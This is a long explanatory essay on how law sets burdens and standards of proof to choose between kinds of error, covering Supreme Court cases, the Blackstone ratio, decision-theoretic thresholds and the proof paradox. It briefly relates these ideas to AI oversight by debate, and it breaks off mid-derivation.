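# Standards and burdens of proof: how law chooses which errors to make, and whether AI oversight should do the same

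## What are burdens and standards of proof for?

Courts often have to decide cases in which nobody can establish the facts for certain. Burdens and standards of proof determine which side must bring evidence, which side loses if the evidence leaves the question open, and how convinced the fact-finder must be before ruling for the side that has to prove its case. The fact-finder, who decides what happened, is a jury in many serious criminal trials and a judge in many other proceedings. These rules can't prevent mistakes, but they can influence which mistakes fact-finders make, and modern courts justify them mainly on that ground.

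In 1967 a New York Family Court judge found that a 12-year-old boy had stolen $112 from a woman's pocketbook. The boy's lawyer objected that the proof would not meet the standard of a criminal court. The judge agreed, but said the state's juvenile statute required only a preponderance of the evidence, "and a preponderance it is". He sent the boy to a training school for 18 months, with yearly extensions possible until the boy turned 18. The U.S. Supreme Court overturned the finding in *In re Winship* (1970), which records the exchange in a footnote.

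The judge punished the boy, which was an error if he was innocent, but letting him go would have been an error if he was the thief. In an adult criminal trial, these errors are called a wrongful conviction and a wrongful acquittal. The judge could not have avoided the risk of error by declining to decide. If he had announced that he could not tell whether the boy was guilty, the boy would have gone home, just as if he had won. Under a rule that kept suspects locked up until the court decided, the same announcement would have kept him locked up. Because indecision always favours one side, the law has to settle in advance which side that will be.

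### The four rules

The burden of production is the duty to present some evidence on an issue or lose the issue without further consideration. If prosecutors offer nothing from which a reasonable jury could infer guilt, the judge ends the case before the jury votes. This protects innocent defendants from a jury that might convict out of dislike or suspicion. It also frees some guilty defendants when the prosecution fails to find evidence that exists. The burden can shift from one side to the other during a trial.

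The burden of persuasion does not shift. It determines who loses if the fact-finder has heard all the evidence and is still not convinced. Its effect is easiest to see when the evidence is evenly balanced. In *Davis v. United States*, an 1895 murder case discussed in *Winship*, the trial judge told the jurors that they must convict if the evidence about the defendant's sanity was evenly balanced. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction because that instruction resolved an even balance in the prosecution's favor.

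The standard of proof determines how strongly the evidence must favor the side that bears the burden of proof. A higher standard makes wrongful convictions rarer but wrongful acquittals more common.

Finally, the presumption of innocence requires the fact-finder to start from the conclusion that the defendant is innocent and to keep it until enough evidence displaces it. The presumption is weak by itself, because a juror could abandon it at the first hint of guilt. Justice William Brennan, who wrote for the majority in *Winship*, accordingly described the criminal standard of proof as what gives the presumption "concrete substance".

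### Three standards and the reasons for them

American courts mostly use three standards. Preponderance of the evidence, the ordinary civil standard, requires the fact-finder to think a claim more likely true than false. Clear and convincing evidence is a stricter standard for a limited group of civil cases in which more than money is at stake. Proof beyond a reasonable doubt is the criminal standard. Scholars often translate a standard into a threshold, meaning a minimum probability. Preponderance requires a probability above 50 percent, but courts have generally avoided putting a figure on the other two.

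The usual explanation of why there should be more than one standard comes from Justice John Marshall Harlan, who agreed with the result in *Winship* and wrote separately. He began from the point that a fact-finder cannot know what happened in the past and can only form a belief about what probably happened. Such beliefs vary in strength, and a standard of proof is society's instruction about how strong this one should be. Some beliefs will still turn out false, whatever the instruction. A weaker standard in criminal trials would free fewer guilty people and convict more innocent ones, so the choice of standard ought to reflect how bad each outcome is compared with the other. (Harlan cited an article of 1968 by John Kaplan, who used decision theory to derive a threshold from that comparison.)

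In a civil suit over money, the argument supports a low standard of proof. An error that costs the plaintiff $10,000 is in general no worse than one that costs the defendant $10,000, so the fact-finder can accept whichever account is more probable. Harlan cautioned that the fact-finder should ask what probably happened, not which side produced more evidence. In a criminal trial the two errors are unequal because, in his view, society considers it "far worse" to convict the innocent than to free the guilty.

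Brennan made this argument about the harm of error in his majority opinion, writing that a convicted person loses both liberty and good name. He also wrote that the criminal law would lose its moral force if people were left wondering whether the courts were condemning innocent men. That is a reason for a high standard even if nobody can measure how many errors it prevents. Three justices dissented, including Hugo Black, who objected that the Constitution lists many rights of the accused but does not include proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

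The middle standard got its fullest defence nine years later. Frank Addington had a long history of mental illness, and after police arrested him for threatening his mother, she asked a Texas court to commit him to a hospital indefinitely. He admitted the illness and disputed that he was dangerous. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979) the U.S. Supreme Court had to say how convinced the jury should have been. A preponderance was too little, the justices held, because a person facing indefinite confinement stands to lose far more from a mistake than the state does and should not have to carry half the risk. They nevertheless declined to require the criminal standard, and their reasons show how many things besides the gravity of confinement bear on the choice:

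- Doctors and relatives go on observing a committed patient, so a mistaken commitment has some chance of correction later.
- Release does a seriously ill person less good than acquittal does a guilty one, because the illness and its stigma remain.
- Psychiatric diagnosis is uncertain enough that the state might never be able to prove dangerousness beyond a reasonable doubt, however dangerous the patient.

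The last reason is the most interesting because it doesn't depend on which error is worse. A standard that no evidence could meet would in effect ban commitment. The justices observed that even the criminal standard is a compromise of this sort, since a state that had to guarantee error-free convictions would need proof beyond all doubt. They also acknowledged that they knew of no study comparing how juries apply all three standards, and they suspected that jurors understand the middle one least well.

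In *Grogan v. Garner* (1991), by contrast, the U.S. Supreme Court applied the ordinary civil standard to a serious accusation. A jury had found that Garner defrauded buyers of corporate securities. He then filed for bankruptcy, which cancels many debts but not those that arise from fraud, and argued that his creditors should have to prove the fraud again by clear and convincing evidence. The justices unanimously disagreed. They reasoned that the preponderance standard divides the risk of error roughly equally, so courts should presume that it governs suits between private parties unless particularly important individual interests are at stake. Nobody has a fundamental right to have debts cancelled, and the justices doubted that Congress cared more about giving people who commit fraud a fresh start than about protecting their victims. Many states at the time required clear and convincing proof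 of fraud, partly to protect the reputation of the accused. The same accusation could therefore face a higher or lower standard depending on which legislature or court had set it, as one would expect if the standard reflects a judgement about how harmful each kind of error is, on which people can differ.

Outside the common-law world, civil and criminal standards are much less sharply separated. *The civil standard of proof* (Schweizer, 2013) describes how continental European courts traditionally require a high degree of conviction in both kinds of case. *Standards of Proof in Japan and the United States* (Clermont) reports that Japan, also a civil-law country, requires plaintiffs to prove civil claims to a high probability similar to the criminal standard. This looks odd on Harlan's reasoning, because it makes plaintiffs with good but imperfect evidence bear most of the errors. One proposed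 explanation is that the high standard serves legitimacy, because the public more readily accepts judgments that appear to rest on certainty. This is close to Brennan's point about moral force, applied to disputes about money.

### Blackstone's ten guilty persons

The best-known statement of the preference for wrongful acquittals comes from the English jurist William Blackstone, who wrote in his *Commentaries on the Laws of England* in the 1760s that "it is better that ten guilty persons escape than that one innocent suffer". Lawyers call the number of wrongful acquittals said to be preferable to one wrongful conviction the Blackstone ratio. Blackstone offered the maxim while discussing rules about presumptions, as the reason courts should admit "all presumptive evidence of felony" with caution. Presumptive evidence is evidence from which a court has to infer the crime. People usually quote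 the sentence alone, as a broader principle for the whole of criminal justice.

He then gave two examples from the seventeenth-century judge Matthew Hale. A court should not convict a man of stealing from an unknown owner merely because he cannot explain how he got the goods. And it should not convict anyone of murder or manslaughter until somebody finds the body, because Hale knew of two cases in which people had been executed for killing victims who were still alive. The second rule also means that a murderer who hides the body well goes free.

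The idea is far older than Blackstone. *n Guilty Men* (Volokh, 1997), a satirical law-review article full of citations, collects its history. In Genesis, Abraham bargains with God over how many righteous inhabitants would be enough to save Sodom. The Roman emperor Trajan wrote that it was better to leave a guilty man's crime unpunished than to condemn an innocent one. Maimonides, in the twelfth century, put the number of guilty at a thousand, the English chief justice John Fortescue put it at twenty in 1471, and Hale put it at five. Benjamin Franklin later said a hundred. These numbers vary so widely that it is hard to believe anyone calculated them, and modern lawyers do not treat the figure as a target. *Benefits of Error in Criminal Justice*, a note in the *Virginia Law Review*, says nobody contends that courts should ensure exactly ten wrongful acquittals for each wrongful conviction.

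Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, complained that writers competed for applause by raising the number of guilty people they would let go free to spare one innocent, until they demanded an absolute certainty that would prevent courts from punishing anybody. James Fitzjames Stephen, a Victorian judge and historian of the criminal law, compared the maxim to arming soldiers with bad guns so that they would miss ten enemies rather than hit one friend. Everything depends, he wrote, on "what the guilty men have been doing". Both objections show that the maxim leaves out the harm done by wrongful acquittals, though neither shows that wrongful acquittals are as bad as wrongful convictions.

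### Reasonable doubt and the fears of jurors

In *What Are the Origins of “Reasonable Doubt”?*, a History News Network summary of his book *The Origins of Reasonable Doubt* (2008), the Yale legal historian James Whitman argues that the formula first served to protect the souls of jurors, and that its purpose was to make conviction easier. He denies that English judges devised the standard to put Blackstone's view into effect.

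In medieval theology, a judge who imposed death or mutilation while in doubt about guilt committed a mortal sin, and the safe course was to abstain: "A judge who is in doubt must refuse to judge." For a time, European courts could leave the hardest decisions to God through trial by ordeal, in which a priest blessed the water or the hot iron. In 1215 the Church forbade priests to take part. English courts turned to jurors, who took on the risk of sin along with the decision. By the late eighteenth century, Whitman argues, fearful jurors were refusing to convict, and judges responded by telling them that only a *reasonable* doubt barred conviction, so a juror with a lesser doubt could vote for guilt without fearing damnation.

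In a long review, *Reasonable Doubt and the History of the Criminal Trial* (2009), Thomas Gallanis, another legal historian, admired Whitman's book but was not persuaded by it. The earliest known uses of the formula come from the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, in the mid-1780s; at an arson trial in July 1784 the judge told the jury that a reasonable doubt "ought to decide in favor of the prisoner". Whitman links the timing to the American Revolution, which stopped Britain from shipping convicts to the colonies and so, on his account, made a guilty verdict more frightening to deliver. Gallanis replied that the punishments that replaced transportation, such as hard labour on prison hulks, shed no blood either. He also pointed out that printed reports of Old Bailey trials became much fuller from 1778 onwards, so judges may have been using the words for years before anyone wrote them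 down. He thought the formula was more probably connected with the arrival of defence lawyers in felony trials, though he conceded that the precise link is unknown.

Scholars disagree about whether the reasonable doubt standard was stricter or less strict than the rules before it. In *Addington* the justices cited one historian for each view. Whitman's thesis is therefore unproven, but the uncertainty discredits the story that lawmakers compared two errors and picked a standard to match. Harlan gave a good reason for keeping the criminal standard, but he did not describe how anyone came to adopt it.

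### Moving the bar and improving discrimination

Changing the standard of proof reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. To reduce both at once, a court needs better discrimination, which is the ability of the evidence and the fact-finder to distinguish true cases from false ones, whatever the standard.

An invented example shows the difference. Suppose 200 people stand trial, 100 of them guilty and 100 innocent, so the base rate of guilt (the share of defendants who are guilty) is one half. The jury can see only whether the case against each defendant looks weak, middling or strong. Among the guilty, 10 cases look weak, 30 middling and 60 strong. Among the innocent, 70 look weak, 25 middling and 5 strong. Now suppose the police and the lawyers on both sides do better work. Among the guilty, 5 cases now look weak, 15 middling and 80 strong. Among the innocent, 85 look weak,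 13 middling and 2 strong.

| Evidence | The jury convicts if the case looks | Wrongful convictions | Wrongful acquittals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | middling or strong | 30 | 10 |
| Ordinary | strong | 5 | 40 |
| Better | middling or strong | 15 | 5 |
| Better | strong | 2 | 20 |

With ordinary evidence, raising the bar spares 25 innocent people and frees 30 more guilty ones. Total errors rise from 40 to 45, so a society that accepts the exchange must think a wrongful conviction is worse than a wrongful acquittal. Better evidence reduces both kinds of error at either bar, but the choice of bar still matters. Good evidence with the lax bar convicts 15 innocent people, three times as many as ordinary evidence with the strict bar. If strong-looking cases were as common among the innocent as among the guilty, a higher bar would free the same proportion of each group.

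Better discrimination between the guilty and the innocent usually costs money. *Convictions*, a review of Whitman's book in The New Republic, argues that greater investment in litigation leads to fewer convictions of the innocent and fewer acquittals of the guilty, provided that the government pays adequately for the defence of the poor. Changing the standard of proof requires only a new instruction to the jury, which may be part of why so much argument about error concentrates on the standard.

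Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have begun to build procedures that resemble a trial. They are working on scalable oversight, the problem of how a judge can supervise an AI that is more capable than the judge. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before the judge; in consultancy, one AI argues alone and answers the judge's questions. The judge may be a person or a less capable AI model, and usually cannot check the answer directly. The judge can accept a false claim (a false acceptance) or reject a true one (a false rejection). Withholding judgement also has consequences, because somebody will then either use the AI's answer or go without it. Like the Family Court judge, this judge is a fallible fact-finder, but here the claimant, the party asking for the claim to be accepted, may understand the evidence better than the judge does.

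## How sure should a fact-finder be before deciding against someone?

In *Winship*, Justice Harlan argued that a standard of proof should reflect how bad each kind of error is compared with the other. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, can turn that comparison into a minimum probability for deciding against someone. Most of the disagreement is about what to put into the calculation. Some philosophers and lawyers also deny that any probability could be enough, because they think guilt can be very probable and still not be proved.

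### Deriving the threshold

A criminal trial can end in a true conviction, a wrongful conviction, a true acquittal or a wrongful acquittal. We can give each outcome a utility, U, a number for how good or bad it is compared with the others. Let p be the probability, on all the evidence, that the defendant is guilty. The philosopher Günther (2026) sets out the steps in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*.

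If the fact-finder convicts, the defendant is guilty with probability p and innocent with probability 1 − p. The expected utility of convicting is therefore

p × U(true conviction) + (1 − p) × U(wrongful conviction).

By the same reasoning, the expected utility of acquitting is

p × U(wrongful acquittal) + (1 − p) × U(true acquittal).

The fact-finder should convict when the first sum is larger than the second. Moving the terms with p to one side gives

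p × [U(true conviction) − U(wrongful acquittal)] > (1 − p) × [U(true acquittal) − U(wrongful conviction)].

The bracket on the left is what the verdict is worth getting right if the defendant is guilty. The bracket on the right is what it is worth getting right if the defendant is innocent. Solving for p gives the threshold:

p > [U(true acquittal) − U(wrongful conviction)] / [U(true conviction) − U(wrongful conviction) + U(true acquittal) − U(wrongful acquittal)].

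In words, the threshold is the stake if the defendant is innocent, divided by the sum of the two stakes.

If correct verdicts do no harm, a wrongful acquittal does 1 unit of harm, and a wrongful conviction does s units, then the stakes are s and 1, and the threshold is s/(s + 1). If the two errors are equally bad, s is 1 and the threshold is 50 percent, which matches the civil standard. The old maxims about guilty men also yield thresholds if we read each as giving a value for s.

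| Source of the ratio | s | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Errors equally bad | 1 | 50% |
| Hale | 5 | 83% |
| Blackstone | 10 | 91% |
| Fortescue | 20 | 95% |
| Franklin | 100 | 99% |
| Maimonides | 1,000 | 99.9% |

These writers differed by a factor of 200, yet all their thresholds are above 80 percent. (A court that applies a 91 percent threshold will not necessarily free ten guilty people for each innocent one it convicts, because the number of errors also depends on who comes to trial and how good the evidence is.)

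Multiplying the harm from both kinds of error by the same factor doesn't change the threshold. If a wrongful conviction does ks units of harm and a wrongful acquittal does k, the threshold is ks/(ks + k), which simplifies to s/(s + 1). A lawsuit over $10 million should therefore have the same threshold as one over $10,000, provided that an error hurts both sides equally. Ross (2023), in *Criminal Proof*, finds it surprising that courts use the same civil standard to decide whether a hedge has overgrown the pavement and whether to remove a child from the family home. A possible reason is that taking a child from good parents and leaving a child with violent ones are both terrible mistakes. If they are about equally terrible, the threshold stays at 50 percent. High stakes are a good reason to spend more on evidence, but they justify a higher threshold only if wrongly deciding against someone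 does more harm than wrongly deciding in their favor.

### What are the verdicts worth?

John Kaplan's 1968 article, which Harlan cited, considered only the harm from wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals. The legal scholar Jellema (2025) recounts in *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory* that Kaplan's formula sets the threshold for conviction at a 91 percent probability of guilt if a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal. Laurence Tribe, Erik Lillquist, and Larry Laudan and Harry Saunders later objected that correct verdicts have value too, and that a correct conviction may not be worth the same as a correct acquittal.

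The objection changes the result considerably. In Lillquist's example, a true conviction has a utility of 1, a true acquittal 0, a wrongful acquittal −1 and a wrongful conviction −10. The correct verdict is therefore better than the wrong one by 10 if the defendant is innocent and by 2 if he is guilty, so the threshold falls to 10/12, or 83 percent. Laudan and Saunders collected proposals that all kept the ten-to-one ratio between the errors and differed only in how they valued correct verdicts, and the resulting thresholds ran from 55 to 95 percent. They added that some plausible values would give a threshold below 50 percent. In Lillquist's example, raising the utility of a true conviction to 12 would lower the threshold to 10/23, or 43 percent.

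Laudan and Saunders also noticed that once correct verdicts have values of their own, we can learn very little from the ratio between the errors. Calling one error ten times as bad as another has a definite meaning only if we have agreed what counts as zero. If we subtract 10 from all four of Lillquist's numbers, the threshold is still 83 percent, since it depends only on the differences between them. But the two errors now have utilities of −11 and −20, a ratio of less than two to one.

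One reply is that the critics count some things twice. Jellema argues that the benefit of preventive detention is avoiding the harm a dangerous person would do if released, so an analyst who has already counted that harm against mistaken release should not also count avoiding it as a benefit of correct detention. Lillquist's figures seem open to the same objection. He set the value of a wrongful acquittal at −1 because it forgoes the +1 of a true conviction. If we count that unit only once, the threshold returns to 10/11, which is Kaplan's 91 percent.

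Günther defends Kaplan's shortcut on retributive grounds. He thinks a judge should aim only to give people what they deserve and to avoid undeserved punishment. Guilty people deserve conviction and innocent people deserve acquittal, so the two correct verdicts are equally just and can both count as zero. Either error fails to give the defendant what he deserves, but a wrongful conviction also inflicts undeserved punishment. It is therefore always worse than a wrongful acquittal, so the threshold for conviction is always above 50 percent.

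To illustrate, Günther counts every three years in prison as one unit of severity. The longest fixed sentence for murder in the Netherlands is 30 years, so s is 10 and the threshold is 91 percent. The maximum for shoplifting is four years and a fine, so s is about 1.35 and the threshold is about 57 percent. He offers this only as a proof of concept, and the thresholds depend heavily on the choice of unit. If each year counted as one unit, they would be about 97 and 80 percent. Taken literally, his scale would also give a crime with a one-year maximum a threshold of 25 percent, which his theory rules out.

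Günther's reply works only if judges should ignore the crimes a wrongly acquitted murderer may later commit, but Laudan's main complaint about the criminal standard is that it neglects those crimes. Some retributivists also disagree with Günther. Michael Moore, who believes that society has a duty to punish the guilty, regards both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals as injustices. According to Teichman's *Convicting with Reasonable Doubt* (2017), this led Moore to accept that a preponderance of the evidence could be enough for a criminal conviction.

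Surveys have also found that people disagree enormously about the utilities. In one that Jellema describes, Nicholas Scurich and Richard John asked about the use of restraints in psychiatric hospitals. The median former patient thought that one needless use of restraints was as bad as 141 failures to use them when necessary. The median psychiatrist thought that one such failure was as bad as seven needless uses. In Kaplan's formula, the patients' answer gives a threshold of 99 percent and the psychiatrists' gives 12.5 percent.

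Jellema's solution is to adjust both the utilities and the threshold until they fit together. He tries this on an invented law allowing the state to detain repeat violent offenders for up to two years. His first set of utilities implied that a 10 percent chance of another violent crime was enough to justify detention, which struck him as far too low. He then reconsidered how bad a mistaken detention would be and arrived at a threshold of about 50 percent. This is a sensible way to find inconsistencies in one's views, but someone who revises the utilities because the threshold looks wrong already has an opinion about the right threshold that did not come from the formula.

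### Where the fact-finder starts

A threshold applies to the probability of guilt after the fact-finder has heard the evidence, and that probability depends partly on the fact-finder's starting point. Suppose the evidence is 81 times as likely if the defendant is guilty as if he is innocent. A fact-finder who thought beforehand that guilt was 50 percent likely should put it at almost 99 percent. One who started at 10 percent should be at 90 percent, and one who started at 1 percent should be at only 45 percent.

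Günther proposes that the presumption of innocence should set the judge's starting probability of guilt at one minus the threshold. With a threshold of 90 percent, the judge starts at 10 percent and convicts only if the evidence is more than 81 times as likely under guilt as under innocence. This has the advantage of treating everyone who faces the same charge alike, but the starting probability is not an estimate of the base rate. If half of all defendants are guilty, a judge who follows Günther's rule will convict only when the probability of guilt is above about 99 percent. The rule therefore counts the preference for acquittal twice, in the threshold and in the starting probability.

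Using real base rates would avoid the double counting but raise a fairness problem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) explains, if fact-finders based their starting points on demographic statistics, they would need less evidence to convict members of some groups than of others. Innocent people in those groups would then run a higher risk of conviction because of what other members had done.

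### Should graver crimes require stronger proof?

Common-law courts officially apply the same criminal standard to the theft of a chocolate bar and to murder. On the decision-theoretic view, this could be right only if the ratio between the harm of a false conviction and the harm of a false acquittal were the same for every crime, which Ross thinks would be a great coincidence. Convicting an innocent person of murder is worse than convicting one of littering, because the punishment is much heavier, but acquitting a murderer is also worse than acquitting a litterer. Whether the threshold should go up or down for more serious crimes depends on which harm grows proportionally faster.

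The standard of proof might be lower for the worst crimes. Punishments have a maximum, so a person who kills a few people may receive the same sentence as one who blows up Times Square. Once the punishment reaches that maximum, a more serious crime makes a wrongful acquittal more harmful but not a wrongful conviction. The risk of reoffending could also lower the standard. Laudan estimated, according to Teichman, that each wrongful acquittal makes possible more than 36 further crimes, seven of them violent, though critics have disputed his reading of the statistics. Together, these arguments could lead courts to convict suspected terrorists on weaker evidence than they require for shoplifters.

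Ross finds this unacceptable and concludes that the criminal standard should not be set simply by weighing the harms of each kind of error. When a court finds a defendant guilty, it tells the public that it may blame him and stop asking whether he did it. Ross argues that a court should therefore convict only if the evidence would lead a rational observer to believe the defendant is guilty. Above that minimum, heavier punishments should require stronger evidence, just as a cook should be surer that a meal contains no nuts if the guest has a fatal allergy. In his view, the harm of acquitting the guilty should never reduce the evidence required.

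Ross argues for this asymmetry with an example. In it, you hear an accusation of sexual wrongdoing and decide that the evidence is too weak to believe it. Someone then reminds you how dangerous it is to overlook a real offender. That might be a good reason to look at the evidence again, or to take precautions around the accused, but it would be strange to start blaming him because of it. Ross's distinction between blame and precaution also fits *Addington*, where the justices accepted a lower standard of proof for confining a mentally ill man whom the state was not accusing of a crime.

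I don't-know cases remain, however.

Ross's rule requires an acquittal when an honest observer could say only "I don't know", however great the danger to future victims. Those victims may reasonably ask why a rule about blame should determine how much risk they bear. His theory also indicates which direction the standard should move, but doesn't give a number. Günther reaches much the same conclusion by a different argument, since in his formula only the severity of undeserved punishment moves the threshold.

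The law could also vary the punishment with the strength of the evidence. Under the usual rule, a defendant whose guilt falls just short of the threshold goes free, and one just above it receives the full sentence. Henrik Lando argued for heavier sanctions where guilt is more certain, since more of the punishment would then fall on the guilty. Teichman illustrates this with two equally common types of defendant, one 95 percent likely to be guilty and the other 90 percent, and a total of ten years in prison to divide between them. If the years are split equally, the expected punishment of the guilty is 4.625 years. Giving seven years to the first type and three to the second raises it to 4.675. But giving all ten years to the first type raises it to 4.75, so the argument supports something close to the all-or-nothing rule it was meant to replace.

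Teichman thinks there are better arguments for grading, mostly about deterrence, and that criminal law already does a good deal of grading. Legislatures create lesser offences that are easier to prove and carry lighter sentences. Plea bargains have a similar effect, because a defendant with a 98 percent chance of conviction will accept a longer sentence than one with a 75 percent chance. The obvious objection is that courts would knowingly punish people whose guilt they doubted. Teichman does not think this rules out grading, and every criminal court does convict some innocent people. But if a court openly gave a probable murderer half the usual sentence, that would be hard to reconcile with Ross's idea that a conviction should settle the question of guilt.

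### When the numbers are high and the proof seems missing

The most famous objection to thresholds is a puzzle called the proof paradox. L. Jonathan Cohen invented the best-known case in 1977, and Ross gives a version of it in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof*. A rodeo's organisers count 1,000 people in the seats, but only 300 paid, and there were no tickets. A photograph shows John in the audience, and the organisers sue him for getting in without paying. The probability that he didn't pay is 70 percent, well above the civil threshold, yet most people feel that the organisers should lose.

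If they can win against John, they can win against all 1,000 spectators, including the 300 who paid. That sounds monstrous, but ruling for every spectator would produce 700 errors instead of 300. Someone who weighs errors by how bad they are can still side with John if they think making an honest spectator pay twice is more than 7/3 times as bad as letting a gatecrasher off. That argument is much harder to make in a criminal version of the puzzle, in which 99 of 100 prisoners in a yard attack a guard and nobody can tell which one stayed out of it. Each prisoner is 99 percent likely to be guilty, so to acquit him on the same grounds, one would have to think a wrongful conviction at least 99 times as bad as a wrongful acquittal.

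Many philosophers conclude that a court needs evidence about the particular defendant, and have tried to explain what it adds. One proposal is that a fact-finder's belief should be sensitive to the truth, meaning that she would not hold it if it were false. A belief based on the attendance figures fails this test because the figures would be the same if John had paid. But no false belief can be sensitive, so the test also rules out reasonable convictions of innocent people, such as those that follow a careful investigation in which honest witnesses all made the same mistake. Requiring the fact-finder to *know* that the defendant is guilty has the same problem, since nobody can know something false.

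Martin Smith's proposal avoids that problem. He asks whether we would need a special explanation if the evidence turned out to be misleading. If an eyewitness says she saw John climb the fence and he did not, something must have gone wrong, such as bad light or a lie, whereas no such explanation is needed if John turns out to be one of the 300 who paid. Ross objects that this depends on how much we know about witnesses. A psychologist who studies memory may find an eyewitness's mistake no more surprising than John's having paid, and it would be odd if learning more about the evidence made conviction impossible.

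Intuitions also change as statistical evidence accumulates. In Ross's example, a bus injures a pedestrian on a route where the Blue company runs 75 percent of the buses and the Red company 25 percent. Tyre marks at the scene match 90 percent of Blue buses and 5 percent of Red ones, and a hubcap in the road matches 96 percent of Blue's and 2 percent of Red's. If the clues are independent, the odds that the bus was Blue are 3 × 18 × 48, or 2,592 to 1. The evidence is still statistical, but few people would hesitate to hold Blue liable.

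DNA evidence raises the same issue in real trials. Police sometimes find a suspect by searching a DNA database and have no other evidence against him. An expert may then testify that an unrelated person would have a one in ten million chance of matching the sample. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some American appellate courts have accepted such a match as enough to convict. But in a country of 60 million people, about six would match by chance, so one in ten million is not the probability that the defendant is innocent. The strength of the case depends on how many of those six could have committed the crime.

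Refusing to rely on statistics can also do serious harm. Workers who became ill from asbestos had often handled it for several negligent employers, and nobody could trace the disease to the fibres from one workplace. British courts let them recover compensation based on statistics about exposure. Ross thinks this was right, partly because the employers were all at fault and the victims would otherwise have got nothing. The example makes a general ban on statistical proof hard to defend. It also suggests that our reluctance in John's case is partly about who can better bear the loss.

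Defenders of thresholds, whom philosophers call legal probabilists, have several other replies. Some say the intuition about John is a bias, since people readily accept eyewitness testimony that is less reliable than the statistics they reject. Others deny that the probability is 70 percent. David Kaye argued that when a claimant offers only a bare statistic, the fact-finder should lower her estimate because the case looks suspiciously thin. This is persuasive if the bus company's victim never asked for the drivers' schedules. It does not help with the prisoners, because in that example everyone has already looked and there is nothing more to find.

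### Comparing the parties' stories

Ronald Allen, Michael Pardo and Alex Stein reject the threshold as a description of what fact-finders do. In their theory of relative plausibility, a fact-finder compares the parties' accounts and decides which makes more sense. Allen and Stein, in *Evidence, Probability, and the Burden of Proof*, say that a good account is coherent, fits the causal facts and covers the evidence. The party with the better account wins an ordinary civil case, but in a criminal case the prosecution's account must be better by enough to meet the higher standard.

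They argue that this avoids a paradox about claims with several parts. Suppose a woman sues for breach of contract and has to prove both that a contract existed and that the defendant broke it. The two allegations are independent, and each is 70 percent probable. She has proved each part by a preponderance, so under the conventional understanding of the law she should win. But the probability that both are true is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 percent, so a court that applied the threshold to her whole case would rule against her.

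Allen and Stein take this as evidence against thresholds, but the multiplication is a useful warning about error. If the numbers are right, courts that rule for such claimants will be wrong 51 percent of the time. With five independent elements at 70 percent each, they would be wrong 83 percent of the time, and all of those errors would fall on defendants. A legal system may have reasons to accept this, but it would not be dividing the risk of error equally.

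Lazic (2026), in *Relative Plausibility Versus Probabilism*, argues that the dispute confuses two levels of analysis. Saying that a computer program sorts numbers describes its task, while listing the steps it follows gives an algorithm, so the two descriptions cannot be rivals. In the same way, he says, relative plausibility describes the fact-finder's task, and probability theory describes a consistent way to carry it out. He relies on a theorem by the physicist Richard Cox, which shows that any numerical measure of plausibility must obey the rules of probability if it meets some basic conditions of consistency. Comparing the plausibility of two stories then amounts to comparing their probabilities.

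This answers some weak objections to probabilism, such as that jurors don't do arithmetic or that they consider the evidence as a whole, but it does not settle which verdicts are right. The odds against John are still seven to three, and learning that the comparison of stories has a probabilistic form will not change the mind of someone who thinks he should win.

The comparison can also mislead when the two stories do not cover all the possibilities. Lazic handles the contract case by multiplying the odds for each allegation, which gives (0.7/0.3) × (0.7/0.3), or about 5.4 to 1 in the claimant's favour. This compares the 49 percent chance that both allegations are true with the 9 percent chance that both are false. It leaves out the 42 percent chance that exactly one is false, in which case the defendant also owes nothing. Günther proves that odds between two hypotheses give the probability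 of guilt only if one of the two must be true. If a prosecutor's story is 30 percent likely and the defendant's is 10 percent likely, the prosecutor's story is probably false even though it is three times as likely as the defendant's. A court that compares only the stories it has heard therefore needs a further check before it can say how often its verdicts will be wrong.

### Evidence that nobody brought

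Suppose the evidence against a man accused of murder includes a motive, threats, the purchase of a weapon and his presence at the scene, but nobody has found a body. Lazic uses this example, which recalls Hale's rule against convicting without a body, to show why it might matter how complete the evidence is as well as which way it points. Dale Nance has argued that a court should have all the evidence reasonably expected from a conscientious investigation before it decides against someone. A 95 percent probability based on a thorough inquiry may deserve more trust than the same figure based on a few facts that the police happened to collect.

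Probabilists can accommodate this to some extent. Lazic suggests discounting the evidence by raising its likelihood ratio (how many times more probable the evidence is under one story than under the other) to a power between zero and one. If the ratio is 100 and the power is one half, the discounted ratio is 10. For a fact-finder who started at even odds, the probability of guilt drops from 99 to 91 percent, which no longer exceeds a threshold of 10/11. He admits that choosing the power may be difficult. The discount may also hide the more useful question of whether someone could still get the missing evidence.

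If someone could produce the missing evidence, requiring it may help the court distinguish true claims from false ones and so reduce both kinds of error, which a higher threshold cannot do. If the evidence does not exist, as in the case of the prisoners, requiring it means that the defendant wins. The court then wrongly acquits 99 prisoners to avoid wrongly convicting one, just as it would with a threshold above 99 percent.

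## Does a 91 percent standard free ten guilty people for each innocent person convicted?

The Blackstone ratio yields a 91 percent threshold if it means that convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as freeing a guilty one. Lawyers often also read it as a count of errors, so that a court that convicted at 91 percent would free about ten guilty people for each innocent person it convicted. *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt* (Pi, Parisi and Luppi, 2019) quotes Judge Weinstein, who wrote in a 1978 case that a standard of 95 or 99 percent means we would rather free twenty or a hundred guilty people than convict more than one innocent person. That is roughly right as a statement of what we prefer, but it doesn't predict how many guilty people a court will free for each innocent person it convicts.

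The psychologist DeKay (1996), in *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof*, showed that a 91 percent threshold can produce any ratio of errors at all, including one with more wrongful convictions than wrongful acquittals. The ratio also depends on how well juries discriminate between guilty and innocent defendants and on the base rate of guilt. (DeKay defended Justice Harlan, whom some critics had accused of confusing the two ideas. Harlan claimed only that a lower standard would mean fewer wrongful acquittals relative to wrongful convictions, which is true.)

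### The same threshold in five courts

Suppose we can sum up all the evidence in a case as a single score, x, with higher scores pointing towards guilt. The scores of innocent defendants follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The scores of guilty defendants follow the same curve moved to the right, with a mean of d. The larger d is, the less the curves overlap and the better the court can tell guilty defendants from innocent ones.

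A score of x is exp(dx − d²/2) times as likely to come from a guilty defendant as from an innocent one. If a share g of all defendants are guilty, the odds of guilt after the evidence are

g/(1 − g) × exp(dx − d²/2).

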